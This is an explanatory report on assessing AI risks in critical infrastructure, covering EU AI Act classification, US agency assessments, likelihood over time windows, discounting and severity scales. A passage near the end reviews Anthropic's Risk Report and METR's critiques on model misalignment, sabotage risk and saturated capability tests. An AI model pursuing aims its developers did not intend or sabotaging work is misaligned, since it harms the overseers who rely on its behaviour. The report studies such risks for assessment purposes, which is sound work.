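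The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take a narrower view of infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that a system must directly protect the physical infrastructure to count. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive. The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

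| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but does not directly change anything |
| Water or gas | Senses pressure in a water system | Predicts gas pipeline maintenance, while independent safety systems keep working |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in data on grid stability | Forecasts demand, where other systems handle the core safety functions |
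| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts network load |

The demand forecaster belongs in the right-hand column only if the condition attached to it holds. After a bad forecast on a freezing evening, protective equipment may save the grid by disconnecting customers. The grid's safety functions have then worked, but people are in danger because they have no heating. A lawyer could argue for either classification, so an operator should not treat the example as a general exemption for forecasting.

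The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are also not binding. The Commission planned further consultation before adopting them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft came out about two months before the EU adopted the new definition.

The guidelines leave two gaps that an assessor should check. The first is software shared by many small operators. If 40 water companies, each serving 20,000 people, buy the same pressure software, it affects 800,000 people. But if no government has designated any of the companies as critical, under this reading the software is not a high-risk infrastructure system for any of them. The second gap is that the guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity, even though the failure of CrowdStrike's security software disrupted flights and hospitals.

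### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. This requirement is binding and reaches the grade "acted on".

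However, Article 9 sets no time window and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A supplier can build a manual mode into a water plant's control system but cannot make the water company practise using it. Other duties help a little. Prabhakar and colleagues note that providers must arrange for human oversight and monitor a system's performance after it goes on the market. The Act's article on oversight mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the danger with a trusted forecast.

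Operators of critical infrastructure have less to assess than other users of high-risk AI. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm and what they will do if it goes wrong. But the article exempts the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. For example, if software chooses which districts lose power first in a shortage, Article 27 does not require the operator to check whether it keeps choosing the poorest ones.

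Providers must report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" is helpful because it can include a bad forecast that led a person to make the wrong decision. The word "irreversible" is less helpful. Power companies almost always restore the supply, so a two-day blackout might not count as irreversible, though it would be reportable if a patient died because of it. Near misses need not be reported, which makes it harder to estimate how often these systems fail.

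Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

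Under this exemption, a private electricity company that installs a control system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could use it for twenty years without these duties. The rule also gives the company a reason to avoid redesigning old software, even when that would make it safer. An assessor should record when the operator installed each system and who decides whether a change is significant.

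National authorities will generally supervise AI systems in infrastructure, even when one company makes both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. In many other sectors, the EU's AI Office would supervise such a company directly. If operators in twelve countries use the same system, their authorities will have to share information to notice a common fault.

### What US agencies have assessed

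Prabhakar and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that its agencies rely largely on existing powers. In late 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency sorted AI risks to infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. The third category includes most of the mechanisms described above. In April 2024, the department published voluntary guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

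President Biden's executive order on AI also required the nine federal agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors to assess the risks of AI by January 2024. GAO reviewed all 17 of the resulting assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, against six basic activities:

| Activity | Fully done | Partly or not done |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 |
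| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 17 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 17 |

Only one of the 17 assessments identified how likely its risks were. Most of the agencies therefore proposed safeguards without knowing which risks were largest, and none fully matched its safeguards to the risks. The agencies had only 90 days and little past data. The department's template also left out likelihood, and most agencies said they had followed it. GAO's findings concern whole sectors, so an individual utility may have assessed its own risks much better.

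Progress since then has been slow. A new template in August 2024 encouraged percentages or rankings but still did not fully address likelihood, and a framework that followed in November covered only impact. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation and planned to complete the guidance by 31 March 2025. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy.

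Operators can find more practical advice in the joint guidance on AI in operational technology that US, Australian and other national cybersecurity agencies published in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, for example by operating pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise operators to understand how an AI system can fail, decide whether they need it at all, test and govern it properly, keep human oversight, and make sure it can fail safely. Asking whether AI is needed is a useful addition because most risk frameworks start with a system already chosen, and a plant manager may find that a simple timer is enough.

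### Ranking systems by what they could disrupt

A US banking regulator's 2026 framework for its examiners bases an AI system's risk on the consequences of failure, how much freedom the bank gives the system to act, and how closely people supervise it. An operator with many AI systems could use the same factors to decide which to study first. Ranking them by capability could pick the wrong ones, because a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

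The framework is advisory and mainly concerns generative and agentic systems in banks, but a water company can use the same three factors. In this illustration, the most capable system comes last:

| System | Consequence of failure | Freedom to act | Supervision | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls pumps overnight | The town loses water | Acts alone | One person watches six plants | First |
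| Forecasts tomorrow's demand | Reservoirs run low | Only advises | An engineer approves the schedule | Second |
| Answers billing questions with a frontier model | A customer pays too much | Acts alone | Staff check a sample | Third |

The table's weakness is that it treats each system separately. If the pump controller and the forecaster run on the same cloud service, one outage will disable both, and the engineer will have to run the pumps by hand without a forecast. The examiners' framework does not require banks to add up their AI risks, so a water company that uses it should also rank its suppliers by how many important systems depend on each.

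### The case for acting early

Pendleton and colleagues argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to handle. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course.

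They recommend applying established technology resilience methods now, while companies are still building AI into their operations. They direct their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, and warn that later changes may be very expensive. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the infrastructure that AI itself depends on. A utility could apply the same steps to its own AI by listing every component, strengthening the weak ones, and switching one off in a controlled exercise to see what else stops.

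The argument about cost is convincing for equipment that will last for decades. Adding a manual valve while building a pumping station costs much less than digging up the pipe to add one ten years later. The argument is weaker for software that the company will replace in two years. The comparison with the internet also doesn't show which safeguards are worth buying. Kolasky has worked for Exiger, a company that sells tools for managing supply-chain risk, so an operator should ask for evidence about particular measures before paying for them.

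### Whether existing safety rules already cover these risks

Many engineers will reply that none of this is new, because utilities have always had to deal with equipment that fails. A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether AI or a tired operator caused the problem. North American grid operators must keep enough reserve to replace their largest single source of power. A 2018 US law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, specifically including those to automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years. The EU directive on critical entities requires an assessment at least every four years, which must cover how much an operator and other sectors depend on each other.

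The EU has partly accepted this reply. Regulation 2026/1744 allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties where product safety laws already give equal protection. This power covers AI in certain regulated products, not the infrastructure uses in Annex III.

Existing rules work well when one system fails in one company. If a pump controller raises the pressure too far, a relief valve should open. If a demand forecast is slightly wrong, the grid's reserve should cover the difference. In such cases, a separate AI rule may add paperwork without improving safety.

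Sector rules work less well when several companies make the same mistake. Suppose three neighbouring grid operators use the same forecasting product, and all of them underestimate demand on the same cold evening. Each had planned to import power from the others if it ran short, but none has any to spare. An inspector who visited each company separately might have found every plan reasonable. Financial regulation shows that sector rules can deal with this problem. Since January 2025, EU law has allowed direct oversight of technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector as a whole. Few other sectors have comparable oversight.

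Another weak point is that staff can slowly lose the skills to run the plant by hand. A review every five years would catch this only if the reviewer asked staff to demonstrate those skills, instead of checking that the emergency plan was still on file.

GAO's review is also a reason for caution, because the agencies that failed to estimate likelihood are responsible for sector safety in the United States. Their hurried work in 2024 does not prove that the underlying safety rules are poor. But an assessor who relies on an existing rule should explain how it would stop the particular failure in question, not just note that the sector is already regulated.

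### Questions to ask the operator

The assessor should get answers from the people who run the service as well as from the supplier, and should ask to see a test wherever one is possible.

1. What happens to the service if the system is wrong for an hour, a day or a week? Ask separately what happens if it stops, since people usually notice a blank screen sooner than a plausible wrong number.
2. What else can staff check the output against? A second forecast is of little use if it relies on the same weather data.
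3. Which other services would fail next, and does the AI system need any of them to work?
4. When did staff last run the service without the system, and how long did it take them to restore normal operation?
5. How many sites or vehicles could need the fallback at once? If the answer is all of them, ask whether anyone has tested that.
6. Which model, cloud service and data source does the product depend on, and which other operators use them? If the supplier will not disclose this, record the refusal and assume that a shared failure is possible.
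7. Can the supplier update every customer at the same moment, and can the operator delay or undo an update?
8. Who has the authority to switch the system off at three in the morning, and would that person have to ask anyone first?

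## Choosing a time window and stating likelihood over it

An operator can explain what happens when its pump controller goes wrong for a day, but the assessor still has to choose a time window and estimate how likely such a failure is within it.

### How long the window should be

The choice of time window depends on how long people will use the system, how long the harm takes to appear, how long it takes to act on a warning, and how far ahead the evidence can support a forecast.

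Suppose a hospital expects to use a piece of radiotherapy planning software for twelve years. If the software's plans give healthy tissue slightly too much radiation, the resulting cancers may take ten years to appear. A patient treated in the last year of use could fall ill in year 22, so the assessment's time window has to cover at least 22 years.

The time window should be at least as long as the time needed to act. If the hospital needs two years to buy and test a replacement, a one-year window will reveal the danger too late to avoid it.

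The hospital may have only four years of records from other users, which is too little to support a precise number beyond that period. But a four-year window would leave out the cancers, which are the main reason to worry. Weak evidence justifies a less precise estimate, but not a shorter window. The hospital could give a figure for dosing errors over four years and a wide range for cancers over 22.

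Five years is a common compromise. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the survey of 272 experts used this window to avoid speculation while still covering emerging risks. For the radiotherapy software, however, a five-year window would leave out nearly every cancer.

### From a yearly chance to a total

If a system has the same chance *p* of a serious failure every year, its chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

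P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

At 1% a year, this gives 4.9% over five years and 26% over thirty. Adding up the yearly chances over thirty years gives 0.3, which is the expected number of failures, not the chance of at least one. The expected number is the right figure for estimating the total cost of a fault that can recur, but the chance that a dam will burst within the period is P(T).

A limit on risk also needs a time window. Suppose a water company refuses any system with more than a 10% chance of cutting off the town's water. A pump controller with a 1% chance of doing so each year is within the limit over five years, at about 5%, but over it after thirty, at about 26%. If the company's policy doesn't specify the window, whoever writes the assessment can decide whether the controller passes by choosing one.

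The formula assumes that the assessor knows the yearly chance of failure, but often the assessor doesn't know whether the product has a flaw at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that makes it fail in one year out of ten, on average, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw and never fails. The chance of failure in the first year is still 1%. Over thirty years, however, it is 9.6% instead of 26%, because running the software for longer adds no risk if it has no flaw. Each year without a failure is some evidence that the flaw isn't there, so the assessor should lower the estimate as those years pass.

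The yearly chance may also change. The general formula multiplies the chances of getting through each separate year:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Suppose the chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every year:

| Yearly chance of failure | Total over 5 years | Total over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles | 3.1% | 72% |

The second system looks safer over five years, but over ten it is more than seven times as likely to fail as the first. Its annual chance of failure cannot keep doubling after that, because it would reach 102% in year eleven. Anyone who assumes a doubling should therefore also explain what would end it.

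Assuming a constant chance of harm is reasonable for causes such as worn parts, when the system and its surroundings stay similar and there is a long record of failures. A rising chance makes more sense when a cause of the harm is growing, such as the number of plants that rely on one cloud service or the skill of the AI models that attackers use. The chance may also fall for a while after installation, as engineers find and fix early faults.

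The best-known evidence of steady doubling in AI concerns the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. METR, which collects the data, calls this length a "time horizon", a term unrelated to the time window of an assessment. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by a little more than one doubling time.

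This supports assuming that capability will rise, but it doesn't show that the likelihood of any particular harm doubles at the same rate. A model that can work for twice as long is not twice as likely to break into a waterworks, especially if the waterworks has disconnected its controls from the internet.

### The same survey over two years and ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey of leaders and experts about 33 global risks. Respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*. The World Economic Forum notes that this is the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. A company that based its priorities on these rankings would put AI near the bottom or near the top, depending on which list it used.

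The survey also ranks AI eighth for 2026 alone, compared with 30th over two years, but the two rankings come from different questions. For the current year, respondents each picked the risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis, and 4% picked AI. For the longer periods, they scored the severity of every risk. A small number of very worried respondents can therefore raise a risk's one-year rank without much effect on its rank over longer periods.

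Misinformation, which AI makes much easier to produce, has its own entry and came second over the two-year period, so AI's 30th place does not mean that respondents saw little danger from it in that time. The rankings also can't replace an estimate of likelihood, because a risk can move up a list just because people have become less worried about something else.

### Separate registers for sudden and slow risks

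The UK government assesses acute and chronic risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which the government defines as discrete events that require an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, communities, the way of life or national security. The analysis was the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks.

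The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register defines the likelihood of an acute risk as the chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. That period was two years for malicious risks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. For example, Hackread's *AI Flagged as "Chronic Risk" in UK Government's Risk Register 2023 Report* cites a 5–25% chance of a major cyberattack on infrastructure within two years.

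A shorter window is sensible for attacks, because attackers' plans and tools change quickly. But the government scores both kinds of risk from one to five and plots them on the same chart, which makes attacks look less likely than they are in comparison with accidents. A 20% chance of an attack over two years falls in the 5–25% band, which scores four. To convert it to five years, an assessor first works out the yearly chance:

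p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) = 1 − 0.8^(1/2) ≈ 10.6%

If that chance stays constant, the total over five years is about 43%, which would score five. Anyone comparing likelihoods from different registers should first convert them to the same time window, or at least state the window beside each score.

AI is hard to classify under the British scheme. In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science ministry keeps a separate register for the full range of AI risks, including loss of control. The separate register fills a gap because some harms are both chronic and acute. For example, workers at a waterworks may slowly lose their manual skills, which leads to an emergency when the software fails.

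### Discounting distant harm

A distant harm may make it into an assessment and still count for little, because many organisations discount future costs. The usual justification is that money invested today grows. At 3.5% a year, $1 billion of damage in 50 years counts today as

$1 billion ÷ 1.035^50 ≈ $179 million

Someone who invests $179 million now at 3.5% a year will have $1 billion in fifty years to pay for the repairs. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1.5%, the same damage counts as about $475 million today. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, used 3.5% as the standard rate for the first thirty years and 1.5% for effects on life and health.

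The investment argument works for the cost of repairing a power station, but it is much weaker for deaths. At a 3.5% discount rate, 1,000 deaths 50 years from now count as 179 deaths today, but lives can't be invested like money to produce more lives later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is "ethically indefensible". Future people may be richer, which is a reason to give less weight to each dollar they lose, but not to their deaths.

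Defenders of discounting point to a real problem in planning a budget. If a government discounts money but not lives, a safety programme will always look better next year, because the budget will have grown in the meantime and can save more people. The same will be true the year after, so the government could put off the programme forever. The government therefore needs some rule about when to spend, but that rule could be a deadline, which wouldn't treat later deaths as less important.

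Some people also discount a distant harm because it may never happen. That doubt belongs in the estimate of likelihood, and an assessor who also includes it in the discount rate counts it twice.

Discounting irreversible losses raises a similar difficulty to discounting deaths. A fund that has grown for fifty years can pay for a new treatment plant, but it can't bring back an extinct species. An assessor can produce a usable assessment without settling the philosophical dispute by discounting repair bills and lost revenue at a stated rate, and reporting deaths and irreversible losses undiscounted, with the dates when they would occur.

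### How well AI forecasts have done

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

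Todd's own forecasts were faster than most and still too slow on several measures:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
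| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the highest rank | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

In December 2024, the researchers estimated that the mathematical problem would take about thirty years, but it took 21 months. A company that relied on their median for a five-year assessment would have left out a capability that arrived within two years.

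These misses are not independent. Todd traces many of the early ones to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. The many forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect one mistake, and the next ones could be too high if progress slows.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy were more accurate than forecasts of what AI could do, so an assessment should not assign earlier dates to every harm just because models have improved faster than expected. A cyberattack may well come early because it needs only one person with a capable model, but eroding a profession requires thousands of employers to change how they work, and there is a limit to how much better models can speed that up.

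Eighteen months of results are very little evidence of anyone's ability to forecast ten years ahead, and nobody has shown the precision that a ten-year probability of "37%" implies. For harms that depend on new capabilities, an assessor should widen the range of dates, mostly by adding earlier dates.

### Ranges, scenarios and signposts

The simplest alternative to a single forecast is a range. It should apply to the whole window, because a small difference in the yearly chance can grow into a large one over a long period. If experts put the yearly chance of a failure between 0.2% and 2%, the chance over twenty years is between 4% and 33%.

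A range works badly when experts disagree about how the world will change, and not only about a number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI will change society much as earlier major technologies did, with effects that take decades to spread. *AI 2027* describes a very rapid advance to machines that outperform people. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in that scenario. This strongly supports the scenario's account of capability but is a much weaker test of the argument that effects spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and an assessor who averages them may plan for a future that neither side expects.

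It is more useful to work through the slow and fast futures for AI separately. Suppose a port is considering a fifteen-year contract for software that schedules its ships. If AI spreads slowly, the port may use the same product for all fifteen years while its staff forget how to schedule ships without it. If AI advances very fast, the supplier may replace the underlying model every few months, and attackers will have much better tools. A yearly exercise in scheduling ships without the software helps most in the slow future, and a right to delay updates helps most in the fast one. A clause that lets the port leave the contract early is useful in both, so the port can ask for it without deciding which future is more likely.

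A vivid scenario can feel more probable than it is, and the real future may match none of the scenarios. Signposts can help. A signpost is something the port can observe that would show which way things are going, with a level that calls for a response. For example, the port might decide to test every update separately if the supplier sends more than four a year, and to retrain its schedulers if they take longer than an hour to restore normal traffic by hand. It has to set these levels so that they leave enough time to respond. If retraining takes six months, three months' warning is not enough.

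### When an assessment expires

A review date is the most common way to end an assessment, but the system may change a week after the assessor signs it. Other events should also reopen it:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Twelve months have passed | Anything that changes in the meantime |
| Capability | The supplier installs a stronger model | Harm from wider use of the same model |
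| Use | The port extends the software from one terminal to five | A flaw that was there from the start |
| Incident | A near miss, or the discovery that a safeguard wasn't working | Harm that nobody has noticed yet |

To choose the right triggers, an assessor needs to know why the current risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this finding for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would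 detect a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, their reasoning implies that if a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, the safety finding expires as soon as a considerably more capable model arrives.

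Anthropic's report covers models up to 15 July 2026, before the company released Opus 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR's review appeared three months after that date. A company that buys a newer model therefore can't rely on the "low" rating without fresh evidence. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the misalignment rating had already risen from "very low" in Anthropic's previous report.

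A capability trigger also depends on someone being able to measure the capability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with models that speed up AI research. With much wider access than before, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the security blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress. An assessor should treat a saturated test as a trigger, because the test may no longer show when a model crosses the threshold.

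*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also contains an example of an incident trigger. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating would have been wrong even if the models had not become more capable.

An assessment can also state its limits in advance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its pilot report on sabotage by its models that the conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. A port could similarly state that its assessment covers the current version of the scheduling software, at one terminal, with two trained schedulers on every shift. Staff would then know that they need a new assessment if any of those conditions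 changes.

For many narrow systems, the condition most likely to change is how people work with the system. Software that plans radiotherapy doses does not become more capable unless its supplier updates it, and a hospital may have rated it low-risk because a physicist checks every plan. That rating is no longer valid as soon as the hospital cuts the physicist's hours, even if the software hasn't changed.

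## Rating severity from one person to a whole society

Suppose an electricity company learns that its new software has a 2% chance of blacking out a city within five years and a 90% chance of overcharging some customers. The company can't decide which problem to fix first until it knows how bad each would be. A blackout may kill people, an overcharge takes their money, and a different system might violate their privacy or deny them a fair hearing. Putting such harms on one scale requires deciding how much money, or how many violated rights, would be as bad as one death, though many scales leave this decision unstated.

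### Gravity, number and remedy

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". As in HUDERIA, scale means gravity and scope means the number of people affected. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the principles, describes a harm as irremediable to the extent that neither compensation nor anything else can restore the victims to a position equivalent to the one they had before. A $40 overcharge is remediable because the customer can be refunded, whereas the death of a patient in a power failure is not.

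Recording the three factors separately avoids the problem with Canada's impact levels, which use a single rating for size, duration and reversibility. But there is no formula for combining the three factors, so an assessor still has to decide whether a grave harm to one person is worse than a lesser harm to thousands.

The guide also gives likelihood a smaller role than most risk assessments do. Severity is "the predominant factor" for human rights risks, and probability mainly helps a company decide which harms to deal with first. On a workable reading, an assessor may use likelihood to schedule the work but may not drop a grave harm from the assessment just because it is improbable. This is more workable than an extreme reading, which would put a one-in-a-billion death ahead of near-certain wage theft.

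### From kinds of harm to levels of harm

Before rating harms, an assessor needs a list of the kinds to look for. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a CSET framework that separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which an outsider usually cannot. Injury and financial loss are tangible, while discrimination and lost privacy are intangible. One case can involve both. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, using a model that treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. Many families fell into debt, a tangible harm, and the use of nationality led to discrimination, an intangible one.

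People disagree more about intangible harm. In one of CSET's cases, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered distress.

The CSET framework does not contain a severity scale, although it is often cited as the basis for such scales. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the spread of harm for later work. An older CSET classification, listed in the AI Incident Database as *CSETv0*, gave each incident a single overall severity rating. It lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, six as severe and 16 as unclear or unknown. A reader can't tell from a "severe" rating alone whether someone died or thousands of people lost a legal right.

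Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a scale that rates each kind of harm separately, in ten categories based on CSET's. Here are four of the ten, in the version that researchers later used for a large survey of experts, as published by MIT FutureTech:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief, local disruption at most | Minor violations at most |
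| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | Authoritarian takeover |
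| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse | Global democratic collapse |

The scale works reasonably well for comparing harms within a category, such as two financial losses, but not for comparing harms across categories, such as a financial loss and a death. An accident that kills 100 people is at the same level as an authoritarian takeover of a country, but Mylius explicitly does not claim that the levels are equivalent across categories.

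The rating also depends on what the assessor treats as one case. If a benefits system wrongly takes $9,000 from a family, the financial loss is "negligible", even if the family can no longer pay its rent. The same loss across 5,000 families totals $45 million, which is "substantial", but an assessor who rates each family's complaint separately will record 5,000 negligible harms.

Mylius used a language model to apply the scale to reports in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. For financial loss, each of the middle levels covers amounts a hundred times larger than the level below, so a two-point error could misstate a loss by a factor of 10,000. Ratings have since improved, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose classifier's ratings now match those of human experts about as well as two experts'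 ratings match each other. The tracker has 13 categories, including new ones for psychological harm and for damage to people's knowledge and beliefs. It still rates single incidents, so it misses diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

When severity is rated in separate categories, a rule that depends on the highest rating can miss a harm that scores fairly high in several of them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. One of its main tests is whether a harm has reached level 4. Two cases, a flood of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm among chatbot users, scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. The scale has no way to combine several 3s into a higher rating, so both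 cases passed the test only because the procedure also lets assessors group related incidents and rate them together.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland applied the ten-category scale to the future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, they recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

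For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which companies and governments take realistic, cost-effective steps. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

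Under business as usual, the experts' average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
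| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers of general-purpose models and public authorities the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

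Survey respondents rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. This is of little help to a power or water company, because the survey grouped utilities with shops, transport and warehouses.

The average severity comes from multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give:

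(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Probabilities of 45%, 5%, 20%, 10% and 20% also give an average severity of 2.55, but with four times the chance of catastrophe. Similarly, in the results, false information and weapons differ by only 0.05 in average severity but by eight percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. Anyone planning for disasters should use the last two columns of the results table and ignore the average.

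### How much weight the percentages can bear

The study describes the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

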